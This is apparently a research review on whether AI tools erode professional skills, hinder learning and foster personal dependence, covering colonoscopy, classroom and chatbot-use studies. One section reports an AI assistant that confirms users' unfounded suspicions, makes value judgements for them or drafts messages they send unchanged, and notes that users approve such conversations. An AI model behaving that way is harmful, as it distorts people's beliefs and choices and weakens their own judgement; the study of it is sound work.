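| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after | 2,356 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| When doctors worked unaided | Between AI days | After the AI had gone | In rooms without AI |
| Result | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% | No decline over three years |

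The amount of exposure to AI does not explain the difference either. The Polish data contain about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, not counting early practice with the tool, while the experienced Norwegian doctors did about 181 each. If skill declined in proportion to AI use, the Norwegian doctors should have lost more.

### Lost ability or less effort

A doctor who spots fewer adenomas on a day without AI may have lost some of the ability to find them, or may be trying less hard. The patient is equally badly off either way, but the difference matters a lot for the doctor's options, because a reminder or a change of routine might restore effort at once, while a lost ability takes retraining.

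Reviews usually attribute deskilling to lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling* summarises this account, in which clinicians hand tasks to the machine, practise them less and gradually become supervisors. It fits the Polish case poorly, because the doctors had decades of experience, had used AI for only about three months and were still doing almost half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

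*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine that supports the idea that effort matters. Researchers asked people questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when the advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made people more careful, and the researchers concluded that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". But the reward helped people both with and without AI, and those with AI still suspended judgement far less often. The experiment also measured the effect of the advice while people had it in front of them, so it provides little evidence about how they would perform after losing it.

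Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a third reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the AI to flag growths may spend less attention on watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be harmless as long as doctors kept the skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. However, reallocation should have improved results when doctors used the AI, and in Poland those results did not reach the earlier level.

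### Radiology, pathology and software

Studies in other fields mostly measure how people perform with AI, not how they perform without it afterwards. The largest gains are in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. These gains create new options for patients and for hospitals short of radiologists, but they don't show whether the same radiologists now read worse without AI. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised, only the Polish one tested whether doctors had kept their skills. He classed its result as a "signal", his label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to confounding.

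Pathology has the same gap. In *An integrated system from microscopy to AI for real-time object detection*, a handful of pathologists and students examined cell samples unaided and then again with AI two weeks later. Two pathologists from other specialties became more accurate, while the gynaecological pathology specialist's accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. Because the unaided reading came first, the comparison measures how accuracy changed while people were using the tool. Testing for deskilling would have required another unaided reading after regular use.

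No comparable study seems to have measured experienced software developers' unaided skill before and after they started using AI. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code and also deleted significantly more. A developer who deletes more might be fixing the AI's mistakes or experimenting more freely, and the logs don't measure what the same person could write alone. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also followed professionals over time, but asked about their perceptions. Randomised trials have tested whether programmers learn an unfamiliar tool while using AI, which concerns acquiring skills rather than losing them.

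### Accountants and pilots

The effects of older forms of automation can be studied over longer periods. A 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Unlike the endoscopists, the accountants had gone years without doing the tasks themselves, so lack of practice is a plausible explanation for what they forgot. One group of accountants cannot show how common such losses are, but the finding suggests that studies lasting a few months could miss deskilling that builds up over years.

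Research on pilots suggests that automation erodes some skills more than others. Margondai and colleagues report that, in 2014 work by Casner and co-authors, automation left pilots' manual motor skills largely intact but weakened the cognitive skills they use to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots' minds also wandered more. However, in their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues cite a later paper as evidence that too much automation has diminished manual skills.

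If the pattern from 2014 carries over to AI, an indicator of routine performance could show no problem while more important skills decline. A test of pilots would need to include an instrument failure as well as an ordinary landing. Similarly, a test of doctors would need to include difficult cases in which the AI is wrong, because these require the judgement that people are supposed to contribute.

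### Fear of losing skills

In a survey of US health workers that Lenharo reports, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Health executives are divided. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System in Ohio recalls similar fears about younger surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says the technology improved over the next 15 to 20 years until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

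These are weak evidence about skills. People who have lost an ability would feel uncomfortable without the AI, but so would people who have merely got used to a good tool. Chehade's story is a recollection rather than a measurement, though it makes a fair point about options: losing a skill matters less if the situations that call for it also disappear. Surveys that measure AI use and thinking skills at a single moment have a related weakness, because people who think less critically may simply use AI more. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, these surveys link heavier use to weaker critical thinking but do not establish that anyone's skill has declined.

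Worry can still be a useful warning. If a department's staff say they would no longer trust themselves without the system, that department is a sensible place to test first.

### How strong the evidence is

The colonoscopy studies do well on two of the five questions for judging evidence, because they measure what doctors can do without AI and take place in real clinics with real patients. Their main weakness is that none of the three had a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. Their conclusions therefore depend on assuming that patients and working conditions stayed the same or that statistics can correct for the changes. The Polish and Norwegian studies can detect large changes in a group but provide little evidence about individuals, and neither followed experienced doctors through years of daily AI use.

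Nobody has yet replicated the Polish result, and the two most similar studies found no decline. The teams are also not fully independent, because Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian paper. Budzyń and colleagues say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the wider medical literature and called for studies that follow clinicians over time. Deskilling among experienced professionals is a credible risk of unknown size. The evidence that AI can help with some tasks is stronger than the evidence that it erodes the skills of the people who do them.

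A decisive study would assign doctors, not patients or days, to work with or without AI for at least a year, and test everyone unaided at the start and end. Suppose unaided detection fell from 28% to 22% among doctors who used AI and from 28% to 25% among those who did not. The second group's three-point fall would reflect changes in patients or working conditions, so the estimated loss of skill from using AI would be three points instead of six. Budzyń and colleagues favour crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it. These need fewer doctors, but a lasting loss of skill from the AI period would carry over into a later period without AI and make the results of the two periods look more alike.

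Such a study should also give all the doctors the same recorded examinations with known adenomas, including some on which the AI fails. Recordings would remove differences between patients, but real examinations would still be necessary to test how well the doctors handle the camera. To separate ability from effort, the researchers could offer a reward for accuracy in half of the tests, then repeat the tests after several weeks of unaided work. If the doctors recovered as soon as they were offered a reward, the problem was mostly effort, but if they recovered only after practice, they had lost some skill and could regain it.

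A trial with patent lawyers already has several of these features. According to its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers draft and criticise parts of patents both with and without AI, then repeat the tasks three months later. Raters judge the quality of the drafts without knowing which involved AI. A second part introduces the tool at working law firms. Three months is probably too short to produce the effect seen in the accountants, but researchers could continue the same tests for years.

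## Whether learners acquire skills when AI helps them

Unlike an experienced doctor, a learner has no earlier score to compare with. Beginners usually improve with any practice, so their scores can rise even if they learn much less than they would have without AI. To measure failure to acquire a skill, a study therefore needs a control group that learns the same material without AI. That group's score on an unaided test is the counterfactual, *C*.

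Comparing people's skills only before and after they use AI could be misleading, because they might have improved more without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without hints from a simulated AI assistant, then alone again. People lost points for each hint they used. Those who lost few points per hint placed 1.32 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start, while people who had no AI improved by 1.95. The difference was only weakly significant (one-sided p < 0.10).

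Whether AI appears to help or hinder learning also depends on the control group. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing what people learn from AI fact-checkers, recommends two: one that practises without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. Suppose people score 60 after practising without AI, 50 after practising with it and 40 after no practice. Practising with AI then leaves people 10 points worse off if they would otherwise have practised without it, but 10 points better off if they would otherwise not have practised at all.

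### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known classroom experiment. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the rest without AI.

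KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that pupils with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor solved 127% more. Everyone then took an exam unaided. The open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

With the no-AI group's score set to 100 on each test, the open-chatbot group scored 148 in practice and 83 in the exam, while the tutor group scored 227 in practice and about 100 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both AI groups were learning far more than the no-AI group. The tutor group kept none of its practice advantage in the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this evidence, cautions that the tutor result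 suggests, but does not establish, that better design can prevent the harm.

Adults learning something new for work can show a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, one of its libraries. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz unaided. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%. The 17-point gap is about a quarter of the control group's score, a larger relative loss than the 17% in Turkey.

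The engineers who used AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in skills between the two groups was largest on debugging, which engineers would need to catch an AI system's mistakes. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, suggests that engineers without AI learned debugging by running into more errors and fixing them on their own.

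### Giving up

Losing AI help might also make people less willing to try. Liu and colleagues, whose fraction experiments appeared earlier, let participants skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants who skipped a problem were choosing not to guess. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results for the last three problems, after AI help was removed.

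| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The uneven exclusions described earlier make the first experiment weak evidence by itself. If all the excluded participants would have solved none of the last three problems, including them would put the AI group at 55% and the control group at 54%, so the exclusions could account for the entire gap. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the AI group in the second experiment still does worse than the control group, at 63% against 67%.

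The effect probably shrank in the second experiment mainly because of the unaided screening test, but some of the original gap may have come from the interruption when the AI group lost its on-screen panel. In the first experiment, only the AI group had a panel that suddenly vanished. In the second, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a panel, containing solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same moment.

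The evidence on persistence is less consistent than that on accuracy. The difference in skipping was significant in the reading experiment but not in the second and largest experiment (p = 0.24). Participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved, so someone who skipped a fraction problem may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and might persist if a grade or a job depended on it.

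### Experiments that found no harm, or a gain

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped people learn. In a supervised room, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations (SD), a unit that allows comparisons between tests with different scales.

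On a surprise second unaided test a week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The AI group's unaided essays were also somewhat better. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so rule-breaking does not affect the later result.

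*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 adults in Argentina on a realistic office task in which they had to work out what had gone wrong in a business and write to the boss about it. AI raised scores by 1.24 SD among less educated participants and 0.83 SD among more educated ones. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The people who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated AI users did slightly better (0.17 SD).

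Cruces and colleagues call this "carry over" rather than learning, because participants did not have to solve a new problem. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it a few minutes later without being able to diagnose the next business. The result does show that participants took in some of what the AI told them, more than one would expect if they had only copied and pasted.

Evidence from real jobs is thinner. Cruces and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors in which an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour on average, and helped novices resolve at least 30% more. Contractor and Reyes think its results are consistent with the agents having learned from the experience. They also cite an experiment by Autor and co-authors in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior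 patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that pattern is general, people may learn most from AI when they already know enough to judge its suggestions.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). An average like this can hide opposite effects of different tools. There are also reasons to doubt the wider literature. Fan cites an analysis of mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, meaning studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which were large enough to meet a minimum standard.

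The results may conflict partly because the AI took over different parts of the work. In Turkey, the open chatbot could solve problems for the pupils, which was the skill the exam tested. For the American undergraduates, the AI could do some of the writing, but the tests covered facts and concepts. These students spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which was probably better preparation for the test.

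### Asking for answers or for explanations

People who use AI to understand a task usually do better afterwards than people who use it to get the task done. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven engineers who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it do all the coding averaged 39%. The undergraduates who had AI do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later.

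These people chose how to use the AI and may have differed to begin with, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations protects learning. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between such groups on their screening test, but the test had only three easy problems and could have missed differences.

Their own data suggest that it missed something. In the second experiment, 37 people had access to the AI but said they had not used it. They practised in much the same way as the control group, yet solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Access to an AI they didn't use can hardly have taught them more, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated. People who asked for hints may have differed in similar ways from people who asked for answers.

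Cruces and colleagues found that, among people who got a lot of help from the AI, those who spent longer on the task did far better on the later questions than those who finished quickly. Spending longer may have helped them remember, but conscientious people probably both take longer and remember more, so the cause is unclear here too.

### Designs that reduce the loss

Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for example by giving them written guidance, requiring them to take notes or using a tutor that withheld answers. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four experiments and made no detectable difference in the other two. Because the experiments assigned learners at random, they are better evidence that the way people use AI matters than the comparisons by type of use, though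 they show only that some kinds of steering work.

*Beyond Access* (2026), a smaller study of an undergraduate statistics course, compared guided AI, unrestricted AI and no AI. The guided group scored about 14 points higher on the final exam than either of the other groups, but the estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. The unrestricted group had the highest average score in the last practice session, which also suggests that practice scores are a poor guide to learning.

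Giving hints instead of answers can discourage weaker learners, and anyone with a phone can ask a different chatbot. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, therefore left the answers available and tried to influence whether people asked for them. Their assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only to people who explicitly requested it. The 704 British participants practised fractions and then took an unaided test.

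Access to this assistant did no clear harm. People who had it solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised alone. Fewer than 40% of those with access ever requested a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Having to request a full answer may have made people try the problem first. But with about 140 people in each group, the result is also compatible with a loss of 6 points, the loss that Liu and colleagues found.

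After each problem, some participants also received feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problem. The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. People who received it solved 67% of the test problems, or 64% if they were also in a reward scheme, which was about the same as people who had never had AI. The evidence is modest because the improvement in test scores was significant only on a one-sided test, which Maier and colleagues had specified in advance.

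The reward scheme did not work. Participants earned 10 points for a problem they solved alone or with guidance, but only 1 point if they requested the full answer. They used the assistant less overall, perhaps including for useful guidance, and those who had the reward without the feedback scored 58%, the lowest of any group. The points were not worth money, so a monetary reward might have had a different effect.

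In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, where points did affect pay, people facing a higher price for hints requested about half as many (3.3 on average instead of 6.7) and improved slightly more. Neither difference had strong statistical support. Improvement was related to how much of their time people spent reasoning before asking for help. After accounting for that, it was not related to the number of hints they requested. This analysis again compares people who chose to behave differently, but it suggests that an indicator should record when learners ask for help as well as how often.

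### Tests after weeks or years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and tested people within minutes. An immediate test may exaggerate the harm, because people who have just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed or not yet used to working without it. It may also miss harm that builds up slowly, or count things as learned that people will have forgotten by the next day.

Tests given longer after studying have had mixed results. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment were still slightly ahead after a week. But in Barcaui's trial of 120 people, which Fan describes, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

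Studies of ordinary schoolwork cover longer periods but do not assign anyone to use AI. One by Strömberg and co-authors followed more than 26,000 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Pupils who said they used AI finished their homework faster and got better marks for it, but their exam scores fell by up to 24%, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* gives the fall on county-wide exams as 1.3 standard deviations. This fall is several times larger than the losses in the randomised experiments, so something besides AI use may have contributed, such as pupils turning to AI when they were already losing interest in school. On the high-stakes entrance exams, the average loss was about 7%.

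The loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found a related pattern on a learning platform. After ChatGPT was released, pupils did worse in supervised tests on problems that AI could easily answer, but appeared to do better on such problems in unsupervised tests.

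Differences in study time may help explain why these findings differ from the gains among the undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and both groups used nearly all of it. At home, a pupil can use AI to finish in ten minutes and then stop. Contractor and Reyes do not claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall, and their experiment could not have detected a loss caused by students studying less.

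### Skills that people may never need alone

A low score on an unaided test of a skill does not by itself mean that the person has lost a valuable option. Few adults need to divide fractions without a calculator, and an engineer with a reliable assistant may never write Trio code by hand. But Liu and colleagues argue that skills such as fractions and reading comprehension are prerequisites for algebra and critical reasoning, so a child who never masters them may be unable to learn later subjects. The engineers' weakness in debugging matters more immediately, because they would need that skill to check the AI's code even when the AI is available.

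The time needed to catch up also differs. An engineer who needs Trio next year could probably learn the basics in an afternoon, while a pupil who has missed years of algebra would need much longer. A junior who gets too little practice, whether because AI does the work or because firms offer fewer entry-level jobs, may be somewhere in between. None of these experiments measured how long catching up takes, but researchers could do so by letting the AI group continue to practise without AI until it reached the control group's score. If pupils who were 17% behind caught up in two hours, they could easily recover the option, but if they needed a whole term, many never would.

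## Personal dependence on AI assistants

People can depend on an AI assistant without losing any skill, so tests of skill alone can miss their dependence. Researchers look for it by measuring how much people use an assistant, how often they accept its wrong advice, how badly they do or feel without it, and how far they let it make personal judgements for them.

Frequency of use and questionnaire scores can disagree as measures of dependence. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten people in South Korea who used AI heavily for work or study. A content creator who used it more than 20 times a day had the lowest score on a dependence questionnaire (16 on a scale from 6 to 36), while an English teacher who used it six to ten times a day scored 26.

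Even the amount of use is hard to measure by asking people. According to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), Facebook users overestimate the time they spend on the site and underestimate how often they visit, so usage logs are a better source.

Results from small panels of volunteers also call for caution. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 96% (22 of 23) in the last, but the panel's membership changed in between. The rise may well be real, but without a comparison group, the study cannot show how the extra use affected people.

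### Accepting wrong advice

The over-reliance rate is the share of an assistant's wrong advice that a person accepts:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given

A user's over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a simpler metric, the share of decisions on which the user agrees with the AI. Users with very different over-reliance rates can get the same score on this metric. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Anna accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 64 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the assistant 84% of the time, but Anna's over-reliance rate is 40% and Ben's is 100%.

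The over-reliance rate can still overstate the harm, because some people would have been wrong anyway. Suppose Anna wrote down her own answers before seeing the assistant's advice. On the 20 questions the assistant got wrong, she had 10 right and gave up three of them after seeing the advice. She accepted eight wrong answers in total, but the other five were on questions she had already got wrong. Researchers call the share of correct answers she kept, here 7 out of 10, her relative self-reliance. Measuring it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which they rarely do in ordinary use.

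The over-reliance rate also needs to appear next to the assistant's error rate. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites an early test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. At those rates, users would miss about 20 errors in every 100 answers. If a better assistant made only two errors in 100 answers and users missed both, the over-reliance rate would rise to 100% even though the number of missed errors fell to two.

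When errors are that rare, an evaluator may have too few to calculate a useful rate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests also tracking whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions. A person who never checks anything may have avoided mistakes only because the assistant has not yet made one that mattered. But even a high over-reliance rate does not establish dependence, because someone who accepts everything an assistant tells them might manage well without it.

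### Handing over personal judgements

Some questions, such as whether to leave a partner, have no established correct answer. In the largest study of how people hand over such judgements to AI, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

A woman might ask an AI assistant whether her boyfriend is manipulating her. If the assistant confirms her suspicion without good grounds, it may distort her view of reality. If she lets the assistant decide whether loyalty or self-protection matters more, it may distort her value judgement. If the assistant writes a break-up message that she sends unchanged, it may distort her action, because the message may not express what she wants.

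A smaller AI model first removed conversations in which these problems were very unlikely, such as technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely. The table gives the rates of severe cases from the summary that Anthropic, which makes Claude, published with the study.

| What the model rated | Severe cases |
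|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Each kind of severe distortion potential appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. These rates are shares of conversations rather than of people, so someone who consults Claude ten times a day counts far more heavily than someone who does so once a week.

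Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human's rating. This is a fairly easy test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would pass whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". Because severe cases are rare, even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of them. The rate for severe reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated only one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. The first filter could have the opposite effect, since it dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

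### Why potential is not harm

A conversation with severe disempowerment potential may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could use this position to disempower the patient, but a good doctor does not. Similarly, the break-up message may say exactly what the woman meant.

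The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted a message they had sent. They found signs that reality distortion had occurred in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), but found no such signs for value-judgement distortion. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the assistant. However, some users might have sent an equally regrettable message without AI, and the study has no comparison group to show how much of the harm Claude caused.

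Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the trend, because the rates also rose within the high-risk topics. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual rather than a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

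Better models could also produce such a rise without any change in how often the problem occurs. Suppose 1,000 people give feedback, including 20 whose conversations had distortion potential and 300 who respond because the model failed at a basic task. If the model stops failing and those 300 people no longer give feedback, the share of feedback on conversations with distortion potential rises from 2.0% to 2.9% (20 out of 700).

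Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard against disempowerment, and a company that trained its model only to please users could make the problem worse. Anthropic used a model to score responses during training. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, choosing the responses this model scored highest left the rate of disempowering responses roughly unchanged.

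All these data come from one company, Anthropic, which studied its own product and used its own model to rate the conversations. Two of the four researchers work outside Anthropic, and the team published its rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis. But outsiders cannot recheck the conversations, and the rates may be quite different for other assistants.

### Loneliness and attachment

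Randomised trials can give better evidence of how assistants affect people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run jointly by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

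On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so something else, such as the season, might have caused either change. Among people who used it for similar amounts of time, those with a voice version ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text, and showed less problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). These advantages faded among heavier users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. All these effects were small.

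The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, after adjusting for their starting levels. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found the pattern concentrated among the heaviest users. But nobody assigned participants to heavy use, so it may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose friend moved away in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

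In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale at first, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth session. Sadness at ending the conversation averaged six points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month. The warm versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

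Kirk and colleagues consider wanting something more while liking it less a possible early sign of dependence, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated, which is more than the study found. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, and it implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

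The trial also measured behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one, although Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to these two groups. People may say goodbye only out of politeness, but doing so takes extra time, unlike ticking a box.

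### Dependence questionnaires

Most researchers measure dependence by asking people about it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all relied on surveys, mostly at a single point in time, and 20 studied university or college students. Researchers had adapted many of the scales from questionnaires about smartphones or social media, and one study took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

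Many scales mix dependence with things that resemble it. One study in the review counted difficulty in stopping as a sign of dependence, but also counted always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which may only mean that people find it useful. Scales can also overlap with each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) dropped two questions from its scale of problematic use, one about anxiety without access and one about failed attempts to cut down, because the survey's dependence scale already covered them. When two scales share such questions, their scores correlate partly for that reason. The study also measured problematic use only in its second survey, so it cannot show whether anyone's increased.

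The table grades how well some of the main scales measure dependence. The details come from *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, and *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*.

| Scale | What it covers | Supporting evidence | Grade |
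|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | Practical and relationship dependence, scored separately | Same structure in a Spanish version; higher scores go with greater trust in AI | Fair |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | Preoccupation and negative effects, among others | Six studies with 1,333 people | Fair |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, loss of control, impaired functioning | Stable on retesting; higher scores go with more use and depression | Fair |
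| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Trust, compulsive use and difficulty without AI in one score | Consistent structure, but no clinical cut-off | Weak |
| Scales borrowed from other addictions without new checks | Whatever the original covered | Little that is specific to AI | Poor |

None of these measures rates better than fair because there is little evidence that they predict anything outside the questionnaire. Links with depression mostly compare two sets of answers from the same person. Links with hours of use show that high scorers use AI a lot, but not that they would be unable to stop. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, reported sadness at ending conversations did predict a small piece of behaviour. People who chose to say goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who did not (66 against 36 out of 100).

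It would be more useful to know whether high scorers do worse when they lose the assistant. Dagnino and colleagues describe evidence that performance declines when AI is unavailable, but the two studies they cite on dependent users' actual skills had conflicting results. For now, a high score can justify testing someone further but is not enough for a diagnosis.

### Taking the assistant away

An outage is a natural test of dependence because it also affects people who would never agree to give up their assistant. In November 2025, a failure at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT. Oh and colleagues cite news reports of how much this affected office work, but such reports tend to feature the people who suffered most. An outage of a few hours also provides little evidence about dependence, since most people can wait that long. A better test would compare ChatGPT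 users during an outage with users of an assistant that was still running.

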